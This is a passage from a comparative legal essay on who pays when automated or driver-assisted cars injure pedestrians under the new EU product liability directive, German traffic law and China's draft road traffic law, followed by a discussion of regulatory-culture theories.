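Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard resembles Florida's consumer-expectation test, but it leaves less room for two arguments that Tesla used in Benavides. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, and one of the directive's examples is a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A carmaker would therefore struggle to argue that a driver's inattention was unforeseeable.

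Manufacturers keep some protection. A better later model does not prove that the earlier one was defective. German courts have previously asked whether a safer design was feasible, much as American courts do under the risk-utility test. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that judges will have to decide which software errors justify compensation.

The larger change concerns defects that arise after the sale. Under the 1985 directive, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose later. The new directive removes that defence for software within the maker's control, and the maker has control as long as it can send updates. If a 2028 update makes a car bought in 2027 misjudge the distance to cyclists, the maker is liable for the resulting defect. It is also liable if the car becomes dangerous because a necessary safety update never came. A manufacturer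 that designs a system able to develop unexpected behaviour as it learns on the road remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, and a maker may escape liability for an outdated system if the owner refused to install an available update.

#### Evidence and defences

The claimant still bears the burden of proof. But once she has presented a plausible case, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, if necessary in a form she can understand. Mondaq's *New product liability directive* points out that German civil procedure has generally had no disclosure duty this broad. The duty is still narrower than American discovery, since judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets.

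The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds that evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The directive's example of a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A driverless car hitting a person in daylight without braking looks like a similarly obvious malfunction, but braking half a second late does not. The court also presumes a defect if a car lacks a legally required data recorder, so a maker cannot gain by keeping no records.

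Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind such a defect typically causes. A broader presumption applies to complex technology, including machine learning, when proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. This is a bigger concession in Germany than it would be in the United States, because a German judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, whereas an American jury only has to find it more likely than not. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

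It also has some complete defences. One applies when the defect results from obeying a legal requirement, but type approval alone is no defence. A maker that follows every safety rule may therefore still be liable, although breaking one counts heavily against it. Another defence protects a maker if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. For software, that test now covers the whole time the maker controls the product, so the defence may fail if a danger that nobody could have found in 2027 becomes discoverable by 2029. Member states can remove this defence for certain kinds of product.

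Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market. Until then, neither a contract nor national law may cap what the victim can recover.

### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

The product directive leaves liability for carelessness to national law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier to prove when an AI system was involved. It would have allowed courts to order the providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's carelessness caused what the system did.

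A job applicant whom a recruitment program rejects because of her sex has no injury or damaged property, so she can't recover anything under the product directive. The proposal would have helped her obtain the program's records. She would still have had to prove that the employer or the developer breached a duty, but not how that breach led the software to reject her. The proposal would have changed little for a German pedestrian, whose claim against the keeper doesn't depend on fault.

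In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026 in a debate on global AI governance. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay, and asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. The Commission defended its decision, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to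 Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, mainly regulates systems before they reach users. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the design, keep logs, allow for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software and safety components in surgical robots as examples of such systems. Parliament approved a simplification package in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The package postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Dao expects carmakers to have to meet these duties, but the Act largely exempts vehicles under type approval and leaves the Commission to write similar requirements into vehicle law.

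Kokalari's answer is therefore incomplete. The Act can prevent some harm, but its fines go to public authorities and compensate nobody. Van Sparrentak's charger isn't an ideal comparison either, because the new product directive already covers an AI system that injures someone or destroys their property. The case for a new law is stronger for losses that the directive leaves out and for systems that escape during tests. A developer whose agent does damage in an internal trial can argue that it never placed a product on the market or put one into service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, makes a similar point in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). He counts the German member Axel Voss among those who see gaps. Voss belongs to the centre-right, so the disagreement does not follow party lines exactly.

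### The standard crash in a German court

In case A, with the automated system driving, a robotaxi's fleet company is liable to the pedestrian as the vehicle's keeper. It owes her the full $1 million, which is far below the €10 million cap, and its insurer pays. She doesn't have to prove fault or a defect. Her health insurer, which has paid for her treatment, takes over that part of the claim. The result is the same for a private Level 3 car. Its driver was allowed to look away and can rebut the presumption of fault, but the keeper, who is often the same person, is still liable and has insurance.

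The motor insurer can then try to recover the $1 million from the carmaker or the software developer. If the insurer shows a defect, the manufacturer bears the loss. If a parked van hid the pedestrian until it was too late for any car to stop, there is probably no defect, and the insurer spreads the loss across its customers through their premiums. The pedestrian is still compensated in full, because a parked van is not force majeure. In the United States, the same facts could leave her with the whole loss.

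In case B, where an inattentive driver was using only driver assistance, the keeper is strictly liable up to the ordinary cap of €5 million. The driver is also liable because he cannot rebut the presumption of fault, and one insurance policy covers both. The victim again collects $1 million. The insurer normally cannot recover that money from a driver who was merely careless, so he avoids financial ruin, but he faces a higher premium and possibly prosecution for negligent injury.

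A defect would matter mainly to the insurer. If the pedestrian sued the carmaker and proved that the assistance system was defective, the maker would owe her the full $1 million, because under the new directive the driver's fault does not reduce the maker's liability to her. In Florida, the maker would owe $330,000. The German maker could seek a contribution from the driver's side. If a court divided the blame as the Benavides jury did, the maker would end up paying $330,000 and the motor insurer $670,000.

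Two differences make the German outcome less generous than these figures suggest. German courts award much less than American juries for pain and suffering, so they would often value the same injuries at well under $1 million. They also don't award punitive damages. But the losing side pays the winner's legal costs at statutory rates, and a successful pedestrian rarely gives up a third of her compensation to a lawyer.

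The German system puts less direct pressure on the manufacturer. A victim who can claim from a solvent insurer has little reason to investigate the car's design. Whether the manufacturer pays depends on the insurer, which may decide that proving a software defect would cost more than it could recover, or may settle with the manufacturer privately.

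## Who pays in China?

In China, the traffic police investigate crashes and decide how much of the responsibility each road user bears, so a victim does not have to rely on her lawyer or an insurer to find out what happened. Compulsory insurance then pays up to a low limit, and the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law determine how the rest is divided. The legislature wrote those laws for human drivers. An August 2026 draft revision of the traffic law would hold carmakers responsible for the traffic violations of automated cars, but it does not settle who compensates the people those cars injure.

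### Police, insurers and courts

After a crash that injures someone, officers collect evidence at the scene and issue a written determination of the causes and of each party's responsibility. In a Legal Daily discussion reported in *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (郑, 2026), the lawyer Tian Yongwei lists the possible grades as full, primary, equal and secondary responsibility, or a pure accident if nobody was at fault. The determination is only evidence, so a court can depart from it. Still, it gives the pedestrian an official account of the crash, whereas an American plaintiff would have to pay experts to reconstruct what happened.

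Compulsory insurance pays first. Since 2020 its limit has been 200,000 yuan per crash, of which 198,000 yuan (about $29,000) is for death and injury. That is close to California's minimum and a small fraction of the EU's. Any extra cover the motorist has bought pays next, and whoever is liable owes the rest.

How much the "motor vehicle party" owes depends on whom the car hit. Two motorists share a loss according to fault. Pedestrians and cyclists get more protection, under a rule that Article 91 of the *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)* would keep. The motor vehicle party pays for the loss if the pedestrian or cyclist was not at fault, and correspondingly less if evidence shows that they were. If the motor vehicle party was not at fault, as when a careful motorist hits someone crossing against a red light, it pays no more than 10%. The pedestrian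 or cyclist gets nothing only if they deliberately collided with the car.

The victim can also sue the car's maker or seller under strict product liability. Tian's examples of a defect are a car that fails to brake when it should and one that misses an obstacle it should have recognised. The Civil Code adds punitive damages if a maker knowingly sold a defective product that killed or seriously injured someone.

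On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes, which confirm that these rules apply to both driver assistance and automated driving until the legislature writes special ones. *读懂最高法新规* (安, 2026), an explainer for the business news outlet Yicai, describes the method that court officials recommend in their commentary. A judge first divides the loss between the sides of the crash, such as the car's side and the pedestrian's. The judge then looks at what went wrong on the car's side and applies product liability or ordinary fault to decide who finally pays.

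The opinions also cover crashes caused by both a defect in a driver-assistance car and the driver's own fault. The victim can sue the driver and the maker together, and each owes a share. If the judge cannot determine the shares, they pay equally. According to the commentary, this helps victims when the driver has no money and the insurance falls short. It does give them a second defendant with money, but the maker never has to cover the driver's share. In that respect the rule resembles Florida's and is less generous to victims than the new EU directive.

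The court also addressed evidence. *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台* (刘, 2026) describes a common pattern in which driver assistance switches itself off a second before impact and hands control back to the driver. The maker could then point out that a human was in charge when the car hit. Under the opinions, the driver's fault does not excuse a maker whose defect contributed to the crash, and a court can require whoever holds the car's data to supply true and complete event records, within what the case needs. The victim still has to prove the defect, although Ji Xuehong, who directs a car-industry research centre at North China University of Technology, had argued that the side with more information should carry more of the burden of proof.

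### Drivers who relied on driver assistance

In China, 70.5% of new passenger cars this year had combined steering and speed assistance, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The court cases that have drawn attention involve cars with this kind of assistance. In those cases, courts have held the driver responsible and sometimes imposed a prison sentence.

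In September 2025 a man named Wang got drunk, fitted his car with a device that defeats the assistance system's checks on the driver, and went to sleep in the passenger seat. The car drove for 20 minutes before it stopped. A court sentenced him to a month and a half of detention and fined him 4,000 yuan for dangerous driving. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court made this a guiding case, a model for lower courts. Drivers remain liable even after leaving the driver's seat, according to Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026).

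Wang hurt nobody, but 经济日报's *智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* (2026), a column in the state newspaper Economic Daily, describes two cases in which people died. In one, a van overturned on a motorway near Huzhou in May 2026, and a passing motorist stopped, broke a window and pulled the driver out. The two had just reached the central barrier when another car struck and killed the rescuer at 106 kilometres an hour. Its driver had set the cruise assistance to 110 and was looking at his phone. He received a sentence of one year and nine months and had to pay more than 2 million yuan (about $290,000) in compensation.

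The second death happened in Suzhou in March 2025. A motorist with a burst tyre had walked about 50 metres behind his car to put out a warning triangle when a car with navigation assistance switched on hit and killed him. The driver received an 11-month suspended sentence and paid more than 600,000 yuan on top of the insurance. According to the judgment, the system could not recognise or avoid stationary obstacles on the road. In an American court, that finding would be the start of a design-defect claim. The newspaper mentions no claim against the maker in either case, and concludes that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel.

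Owners do sometimes seek compensation from the maker. In August 2026 a Mr Zou was driving a Li Auto electric car in Sichuan with driver assistance on when it crossed a solid line on a downhill stretch and hit an oncoming car. He braked only after it had knocked off the other car's mirror. The police held him fully responsible. *理想车主辅助驾驶撞车定全责，索赔 5 万遭拒* (2026), a report in the business magazine 经理人杂志, says that Zou wanted 50,000 yuan for his losses, while Li Auto offered about 18,000 for towing and travel and insisted that the driver is primarily responsible.

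The lawyer Fu Jian told the magazine that the police finding does not clear the company, which may still be liable if the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. The police divide responsibility among the people on the road, who usually don't include the carmaker. Someone has to bring a separate case about the car, and few owners will do that over a sum like Zou's.

The court's opinions also allow buyers to sue a maker or seller whose advertising misled them about how automated the car is. If the advertising amounts to fraud, Tian notes, consumer law gives the buyer a refund plus three times the price. This money goes to the customer, and a pedestrian who never saw the advertisement cannot claim it.

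### Local rules and pilot zones

Chinese cities made rules for automated driving before the national legislature did. Yu, Zhu and Zheng (2025) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* that it was still too early for a national law.

Under Shenzhen's regulation, in force since August 2022, the driver of an automated car pays the victim when the car's side is responsible for a crash. If the car is fully automated and has no driver, its owner or manager pays. Whoever pays can then seek to recover the money from the maker or seller if a defect caused the harm. The victim therefore doesn't have to argue over whether the software was at fault, but the driver of a Level 3 car pays first even if the system was driving when the crash happened.

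Beijing's regulation took effect in April 2025. The city government's consultation draft, *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例（征求意见稿）*, covered cars at Level 3 and above and confined them to areas and roads that the city designates. Other places put more responsibility on the driver. A 2023 proposal in Jiangsu province, described in JSChina's *Jiangsu makes draft of self-driving vehicles regulations for road safety*, would have required the driver of even a highly automated car to stay in the seat, watch the surroundings and answer for traffic violations. The driver would have carried this liability while gaining little from the automation.

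National ministries added their own trials. 段, 王 and colleagues (2023) explain in a law firm's guide, *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*, that a 2023 programme lets selected Level 3 and Level 4 models onto roads in limited areas, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The carmaker must apply jointly with the organisation that will run the cars, and that organisation must meet requirements on crash liability. The first two Level 3 models received permits in December 2025, for parts of Beijing and Chongqing. Separate guidelines for transport services require trained staff on board but let driverless taxis use remote monitoring instead, according to CSET's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre. Under national rules from 2021, each test car must also carry at least 5 million yuan (about $730,000)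 of liability cover. A pedestrian hit by a test car in a pilot zone therefore has much better financial protection than one hit by an ordinary motorist with only compulsory insurance.

### What would the 2026 draft change?

The State Council, China's cabinet, sent the revision to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress on 25 August 2026. Public comment ran until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Standing Committee normally reads a bill three times before voting. The Legal Daily discussion of 28 November still refers only to the first reading, so the text may change.

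Article 95 separates automated driving from driver assistance roughly where the SAE scale does. A car with only driver assistance counts as an ordinary car, and so does an automated car whose system is off. The new chapter would therefore not help the drivers in Huzhou and Suzhou.

Under Article 96, an automated car must pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules before the authorities admit the model to the market. A qualified testing agency runs the test, so the procedure is closer to European type approval than to American self-certification. The maker must also ensure that the system cannot be switched on outside its design conditions. The plaintiffs in Benavides wanted the same restriction from Tesla, but the Chinese duty would not cover Autopilot, which was driver assistance rather than automated driving. Owners may not alter the system. Anyone who installs an automated driving system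 without permission must remove it or have the car scrapped, and faces a fine of at least 20,000 yuan.

Article 97 has received the most attention. If an automated car commits a traffic violation while its system is active, the police deal with the maker or importer instead of the person in the car. A company that believes the violation had nothing to do with the system has to prove it. 李 (2026), in *中国拟为自动驾驶划出“法治跑道”*, a China News Service report, writes that the legislators had in mind some carmakers that sold driver assistance as self-driving and then blamed customers for not taking over in time. But Article 97 does not cover driver assistance, so those customers have to rely on the court's opinions and the rules against false advertising.

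Several articles give the authorities information and control. Article 98 lets the police retrieve a car's data after a crash and obliges the maker to cooperate. Article 100 extends that duty to registration, traffic management and violations. If an automated driving system poses a safety risk, Article 101 requires the authorities to order the maker to suspend or stop its use. They must also order the maker to recall, repair, replace or take back the cars and to compensate for losses. The article does not specify whose losses count, so the scope of the duty to compensate is unclear. Article 102 requires makers to train owners, supply a manual that ordinary people can follow, and advertise only what the system can do within its design conditions.

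Article 99 requires compulsory insurance for automated vehicles and leaves the details to the State Council. It also encourages makers, importers and owners to buy commercial cover. The draft does not set the amount of compulsory cover, which would matter more to an injured pedestrian than most of the chapter's provisions. Two mandatory technical standards, one for driver assistance and one for automated driving, will take effect during 2027, but they govern how the systems must perform, not who pays.

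### Does the maker answer for violations or for crashes?

Press reports disagree about what Article 97 means. Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026) reports that the maker or importer will be responsible if an accident occurs while the system is active. It quotes Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association as saying that responsibility, which used to lie entirely with the person, now lies with the carmaker. Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that the new duty covers only traffic violations, which matches the text of Article 97.

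Violations and compensation involve different parties and very different sums. A violation is between the police and whoever broke the rule. If an automated car runs a red light on an empty street, Article 97 covers the whole event. For most violations by motorists, the draft sets a fine of 50 to 200 yuan, or up to 500 yuan (about $70) in serious cases. That provision names drivers, owners and managers but not makers, and Article 103 leaves the details to the Ministry of Public Security. Compensation is between the victim and the car's side, and it can run to millions of yuan. It is governed by Article 91, which does not mention automated driving.

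If the car ran a red light and then hit someone, the violation is still good evidence that the car's side was at fault. But a car can hit someone without breaking any rule, and Article 97 does not apply in that case.

Zheng Fei, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law who advised the government on these provisions, says in Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) that they do not fully address civil compensation, product liability or criminal liability. They also leave open who is liable during the handover. Suppose a Level 3 car asks its driver to take over and hits a cyclist four seconds later. If the system still counts as active, the manufacturer is responsible for any violation. If it switched off after two seconds, the car was legally an ordinary one. German law requires the driver to respond without delay, so a court can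 judge the driver's response. Zheng also warns that carmakers could deactivate a system or tamper with it after an accident to avoid liability, and he wants clearer rules on how long they must keep data and how to protect it.

Wang Tiemin, a member of the Standing Committee, proposed assigning responsibility by level of automation. That would help with Level 3, but it would not by itself settle how much time the driver gets to take over.

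Criminal law has a similar gap. In the law journal article *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, 皮 argues that existing crimes hardly fit a crash under automated control. On this view, a person in the driving seat who fails to take over does not commit the usual traffic offence unless a special law creates a duty to take over. The article proposes making producers responsible for safety throughout the car's life, with criminal penalties for those who seriously neglect it. By contrast, the Huzhou driver, who was using driver assistance, went to prison for looking at his phone.

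### What does the public carry?

The Chinese state does much of the work of managing these risks but bears a smaller share of the cost of injuries. It chooses the roads where people will encounter automated cars. According to ministry figures cited by Xinhua, more than 57,000 kilometres of road were open for testing and demonstration by August 2026. Cities also pay for equipment. Beijing set up its pilot zone in 2020. *关于《北京市自动驾驶汽车条例（征求意见稿）》的说明* (2024), the official note to the city's draft regulation, reports that Beijing had licensed 31 firms to test there and planned to cover 600 square kilometres with roadside sensors and communications. Article 93 of the national draft makes those who build and maintain roads liable for certain failings that cause crashes. If this liability extends to roadside equipment, a public body could have to pay part of the loss when a faulty sensor contributes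 to a crash.

The police also retrieve the data and commission the experts, work that private parties do elsewhere. This spares the victim the cost but leaves her dependent on how well the police do it. Under the draft, a party who disputes an expert report has three days to ask for a new one, which is very little time for someone in hospital to find a specialist in driving software.

Public money comes mainly through the social assistance fund for road accidents. Under Article 90, the fund would advance funeral costs and some or all of the cost of emergency treatment in three main situations: the treatment costs more than compulsory insurance covers, the car had no such insurance, or nobody can identify the car. The fund can then recover the money from the person responsible, and it also receives the fines on uninsured motorists. 张 and 彭 (2026) note in the People's Daily report *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*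 that the revision would widen both the situations and the costs the fund covers. But Article 90 does not provide for lost wages or years of care, which make up most of the loss in a serious injury.

### The standard crash in a Chinese court

The pedestrian's $1 million loss is about 6.87 million yuan at the exchange rate in Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law* (2026). Chinese courts would usually value the same injuries at much less, as the award in Huzhou suggests, but using the same sum makes the systems comparable.

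In case A, the automated system was driving. The police retrieve the data and determine responsibility, and compulsory insurance pays about $29,000. Because the pedestrian did nothing wrong, the motor vehicle party owes her the remaining $971,000. For a robotaxi, that party is in practice the company that runs it, and the pedestrian can probably collect. For a private Level 3 car, the draft does not specify whether that party is the owner, the person in the driving seat or the maker. Shenzhen's regulation requires the driver to pay first. At the national level, the court's commentary directs judges to consider the cause of the crash, so the maker pays if someone proves a defect. Article 97 does not fill the gap, because it reverses the burden of proof only for violations.

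If the parked van hid the pedestrian until no car could have stopped, neither side was at fault. The first part of the rule in Article 91 entitles her to compensation for her whole loss because she was blameless. The last part, as worded, caps what the car's side owes at 10% because it was blameless too. Under that cap she would collect only a little over $100,000, since compulsory insurance also pays much less when the insured motorist was not at fault. The draft repeats this older conflict without saying which part prevails. A German court would award her the full loss, and an American court might award her nothing.

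Who finally bears the loss remains unsettled even after the victim is paid. In October 2026 the Beijing Financial Court, the city's financial regulator and the national insurance association published a joint analysis of likely disputes over smart cars. It treats the insurer's recourse as one of three main problems, alongside proof from vehicle data and the question of who is liable in the first place.

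In case B, only driver assistance was on and the driver was not watching. The police would almost certainly assign him full responsibility, and he may face prosecution. The table below assumes he has compulsory insurance, 2 million yuan (about $290,000) of voluntary cover and no other money. Sums are rounded to the nearest $10,000, and compulsory insurance is deducted before the rest is divided.

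| Outcome in case B | Maker pays | Driver's insurers pay | Left with the victim, her health insurer or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cannot prove a defect | $0 | $320,000 | $680,000 |
| She proves one, and the court puts 33% on the maker, as in Benavides | $320,000 | $320,000 | $360,000 |
| She proves one, and the court cannot work out the shares | $490,000 | $320,000 | $190,000 |

The voluntary policy matters as much to her as a successful claim against the maker. She would bear about $970,000 of the loss, almost exactly as much as in California, if the driver had only compulsory cover and she could not prove a defect. The draft would not change any of these figures, because the car in case B is an ordinary car under Article 95.

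## Does regulatory culture explain the differences?

The pedestrian in the standard crash has the same injuries and $1 million loss in every country, but what she has to prove and how much she collects vary widely. The table compares Florida, Germany and China. For case B, it uses the insurance limits and division of fault from the earlier examples.

| | Florida | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
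| **Case A** (automated system driving): first to pay her claim | The operator or developer, once she wins or settles | The keeper's insurer | The compulsory insurer, up to $29,000, then the car's side |
| Case A: pays in the end | The operator or developer, but the victim's side if she cannot prove her case | The insurer, or the maker if the insurer proves a defect | The robotaxi company, or the maker if someone proves a defect; unsettled for private cars |
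| **Case B** (driver assistance, inattentive driver): first to pay her claim | The driver's insurer, up to $30,000 | The keeper's insurer, in full | The driver's insurers, up to $320,000 |
| Case B: pays in the end | The victim's side bears $640,000 to $970,000 | The insurer, with a share for the maker if someone proves a defect | The victim's side bears $190,000 to $680,000 |
| Who must prove what | She must prove negligence or a defect | She must prove only that the car's operation injured her | The police determine responsibility; whoever pursues the maker must prove a defect |

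"The victim's side" here means the pedestrian, her health insurer and the public.

Regulatory culture would explain this table if each country's lasting habits had produced its column and would produce something similar for the next machine. Testing this requires evidence from beyond the crash. Otherwise, one could easily infer from a generous German insurance rule that Germans are cautious, then use that caution to explain the rule.

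### What the theories claim

The political scientist Robert Kagan gives the best-developed account of the American column, calling the American style adversarial legalism. Kagan and Axelrad, in *Regulatory Encounters* (2000), define it as a style in which people readily take disputes into formal legal procedures and the parties' lawyers, rather than judges or officials, make the claims and gather the evidence. Kagan contrasts this with bureaucratic legalism, which is just as formal but leaves officials in control. Benavides is a clear case of adversarial legalism, since the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the record of McGee's strikeouts and a jury weighed it. A Chinese police determination is closer to bureaucratic legalism, as is a German trial, in which the judge leads the fact-finding and selects the experts.

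Kagan traces the American style to mistrust of concentrated power in both government and business. Between 1964 and 1972, Congress passed a wave of environmental, consumer and anti-discrimination laws. Reformers feared that industry would capture the agencies enforcing them, while businesses feared that the agencies would be hostile, so both sides wanted detailed rules and a right to go to court. In *Regulation in a Litigious State*, a more recent interview with The Regulatory Review, Kagan still names distrust of bureaucracy as the most important cause.

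The book's evidence is ten case studies, each of one multinational company doing the same business in the United States and at least one other rich country. A chemical company needed a little over a year to get British approval for investigating and cleaning up a contaminated site, and slightly over five years in the Netherlands. At two American sites it took eleven and fifteen years. Comparing the same company across countries rules out many other explanations for the delay. But the accounts come largely from company officials, and they date from the 1990s.

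Kagan expected deep-rooted legal cultures to keep adversarial legalism out of Europe. *Kagan the Comparativist* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) praises the concept but disputes that prediction. The EU's new product liability directive supports the objection because it lets claimants obtain a manufacturer's documents through the courts, as Americans have long done. *The Same Only Different*, another response to Kagan, observes that the rest of the world has also been catching up with the United States on judicial review since the Second World War.

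Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, studies what the public expects from official knowledge. *Civic Epistemologies* defines these expectations as culturally specific ideas of how a state should produce, test and use expertise. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) compares how the United States, Britain and Germany handled abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetically modified crops. The United States generally let new products onto the market and left complaints to the courts. Britain relied on expert bodies to judge cases one by one, while Germany preferred clear legal rules that left officials and scientists little discretion.

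Germany's 2004 law on genetically modified crops required a national register of the crops and made growers pay damages to neighbours whose fields they contaminated. Growers, like the keepers of cars, were made to pay for harm caused by a hazard they had introduced.

Applying Jasanoff's account to cars raises two difficulties. First, Jasanoff links the German preference for clear rules to the country's postwar legal and political order, but the vehicle keeper's strict liability dates from 1909. Second, Jasanoff attributes exceptions to other causes. President George W. Bush's restriction of federal funding for embryonic stem cell research was unusually cautious for a country that supposedly favours innovation, and Jasanoff explains it as electoral calculation. That may be right, but if elections can explain any policy that doesn't fit the culture, no policy could count against the theory.

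Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, proposes a simpler division in *Digital Empires* (2023): a market-driven model of digital regulation in the United States, a rights-driven one in the EU and a state-driven one in China. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, describe the Chinese model as a hybrid, with central control on the surface and considerable local experiment and competition underneath. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in China*, also compare three "digital empires" and attribute some of the differences in how these powers assess AI security to legal traditions and sociopolitical contexts.

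These labels were made for platforms and data, and they predict little about how each system handles the crash. The market-driven system produced a $200 million punitive award against a carmaker. The rights-driven system leaves the pedestrian's compensation mainly to national traffic law, which in Germany means a liability rule more than a century old. The state-driven system requires so little insurance that a badly injured pedestrian may depend on whatever extra cover the driver bought.

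In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang attributes China's approach to the government's interests. She argues that recent AI rules give the public little protection and mainly signal to companies and local officials that Beijing wants growth, although many observers saw the early rules as a restraint on the industry. The government makes policy for the AI industry, invests in it, supplies it with data and buys its products, so it has little reason to regulate strictly, except where AI threatens its control of public debate.

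Zhang's evidence also counts against the idea of a fixed regulatory culture. Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese regulators cracked down on technology companies faster than American or European regulators could have. When the economy slumped in early 2023, the government turned to restoring business confidence. Habits that last for generations cannot explain such a quick reversal. Zhang noted in 2024 that AI's social harms did not yet threaten stability, which suggests that stricter rules would come once they did. The 2026 draft traffic law, which would hold carmakers responsible for their systems' violations, is consistent with that, but equally consistent with legislators reacting to misleading advertisements and road deaths, as they do in most countries.

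### Are Europeans more cautious than Americans?

If a general attitude to risk explained the differences in the table, it should also show up in rules on food, chemicals and workplaces. The political scientist David Vogel once described distinct national styles of regulation. But he later argued, as an essay in The Regulatory Review describes, that American standards were generally stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990, for instance on pesticides and car emissions, and that European standards have generally been stricter since.

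The causes Vogel gives are changes in public opinion, political leaders' preferences and the criteria for judging policies. An earlier essay by Vogel also lists regulatory failures. None of these is a lasting national temperament. Scholars Strategy Network adds that in 1995, as Republicans took control of Congress and turned against regulation, the EU admitted Sweden, Finland and Austria, all with strong environmental policies.

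Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, doubted that the famous cases were typical. They collected 11,992 entries from lists of risks in the literature, dropped those about other regions and merged the duplicates. This left 2,878 risks, from which they drew 100 at random.

Two of the researchers then independently compared the rules on each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was stricter, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers could not tell. The researchers also rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 3 and settled disagreements by discussion. The weighted score for a risk is therefore

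score = (1/35) · Σ (cₜ / 3) · sₜ

where sₜ is the judgement for year t and cₜ is the confidence in it. Suppose the rules were equal until 1989 and Europe was stricter for the remaining 15 years. With full confidence throughout, the score is 15/35, or about 0.43. With a confidence of 1, it falls to 0.14.

Across all 100 risks, the average was 0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. Europe scored slightly higher on transport (0.15), but with only 13 risks in that category the difference could easily be chance. The clearest gap was in alcohol, tobacco and other drugs, where the United States was stricter. The individual risks followed very different paths:

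| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990. The weighted average rose by 0.06 between the first five years and the last five, equivalent to three risks in a hundred switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. But this is weak evidence of a trend, because the two researchers' weighted scores differed by more than that, 0.10 on average, partly because they rated their confidence differently.

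The method has other limits, most of which Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge. They found no rules for 12 of the risks and scored these as ties, which makes the two sides look more alike. They compared written rules but not enforcement, and gave trivial and deadly risks the same weight. "Europe" often meant the strictest European country they could find. The data stop in 2004 and do not cover China.

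Vogel objected that his argument concerned important risks caused by business. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) responded in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*. They re-examined the sample and judged that business caused at least 80 of the 100 risks, only five of which showed a full reversal from stricter American to stricter European rules. They also pointed out that since 1990 the United States has been stricter on tobacco and fine-particle pollution, which are among the deadliest risks in either book. Both sides agree that a fixed national culture cannot explain rules that change so much. Wiener and colleagues give more weight to particular crises, the institutions that handled them, and borrowing between countries.

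According to *The International Risk Governance Council*, American and European technical standards for vehicle safety differ, but safety outcomes are similar.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Europeans are cautious and Americans bold in general. It is much weaker evidence against Kagan's theory, which is about how a country enforces rules and settles disputes, not about how strict the rules are. Two countries can set identical limits on a chemical and still disagree over whether an inspector or a plaintiff's lawyer should enforce them. The study also did not measure who pays after an injury, which is the question in the table.

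### Britain, Japan and South Korea

Other countries offer a more direct test. If culture shapes liability law, British law should resemble American law, since the two countries share a language and a common-law tradition. Japanese and South Korean law should resemble each other and perhaps also Chinese law.

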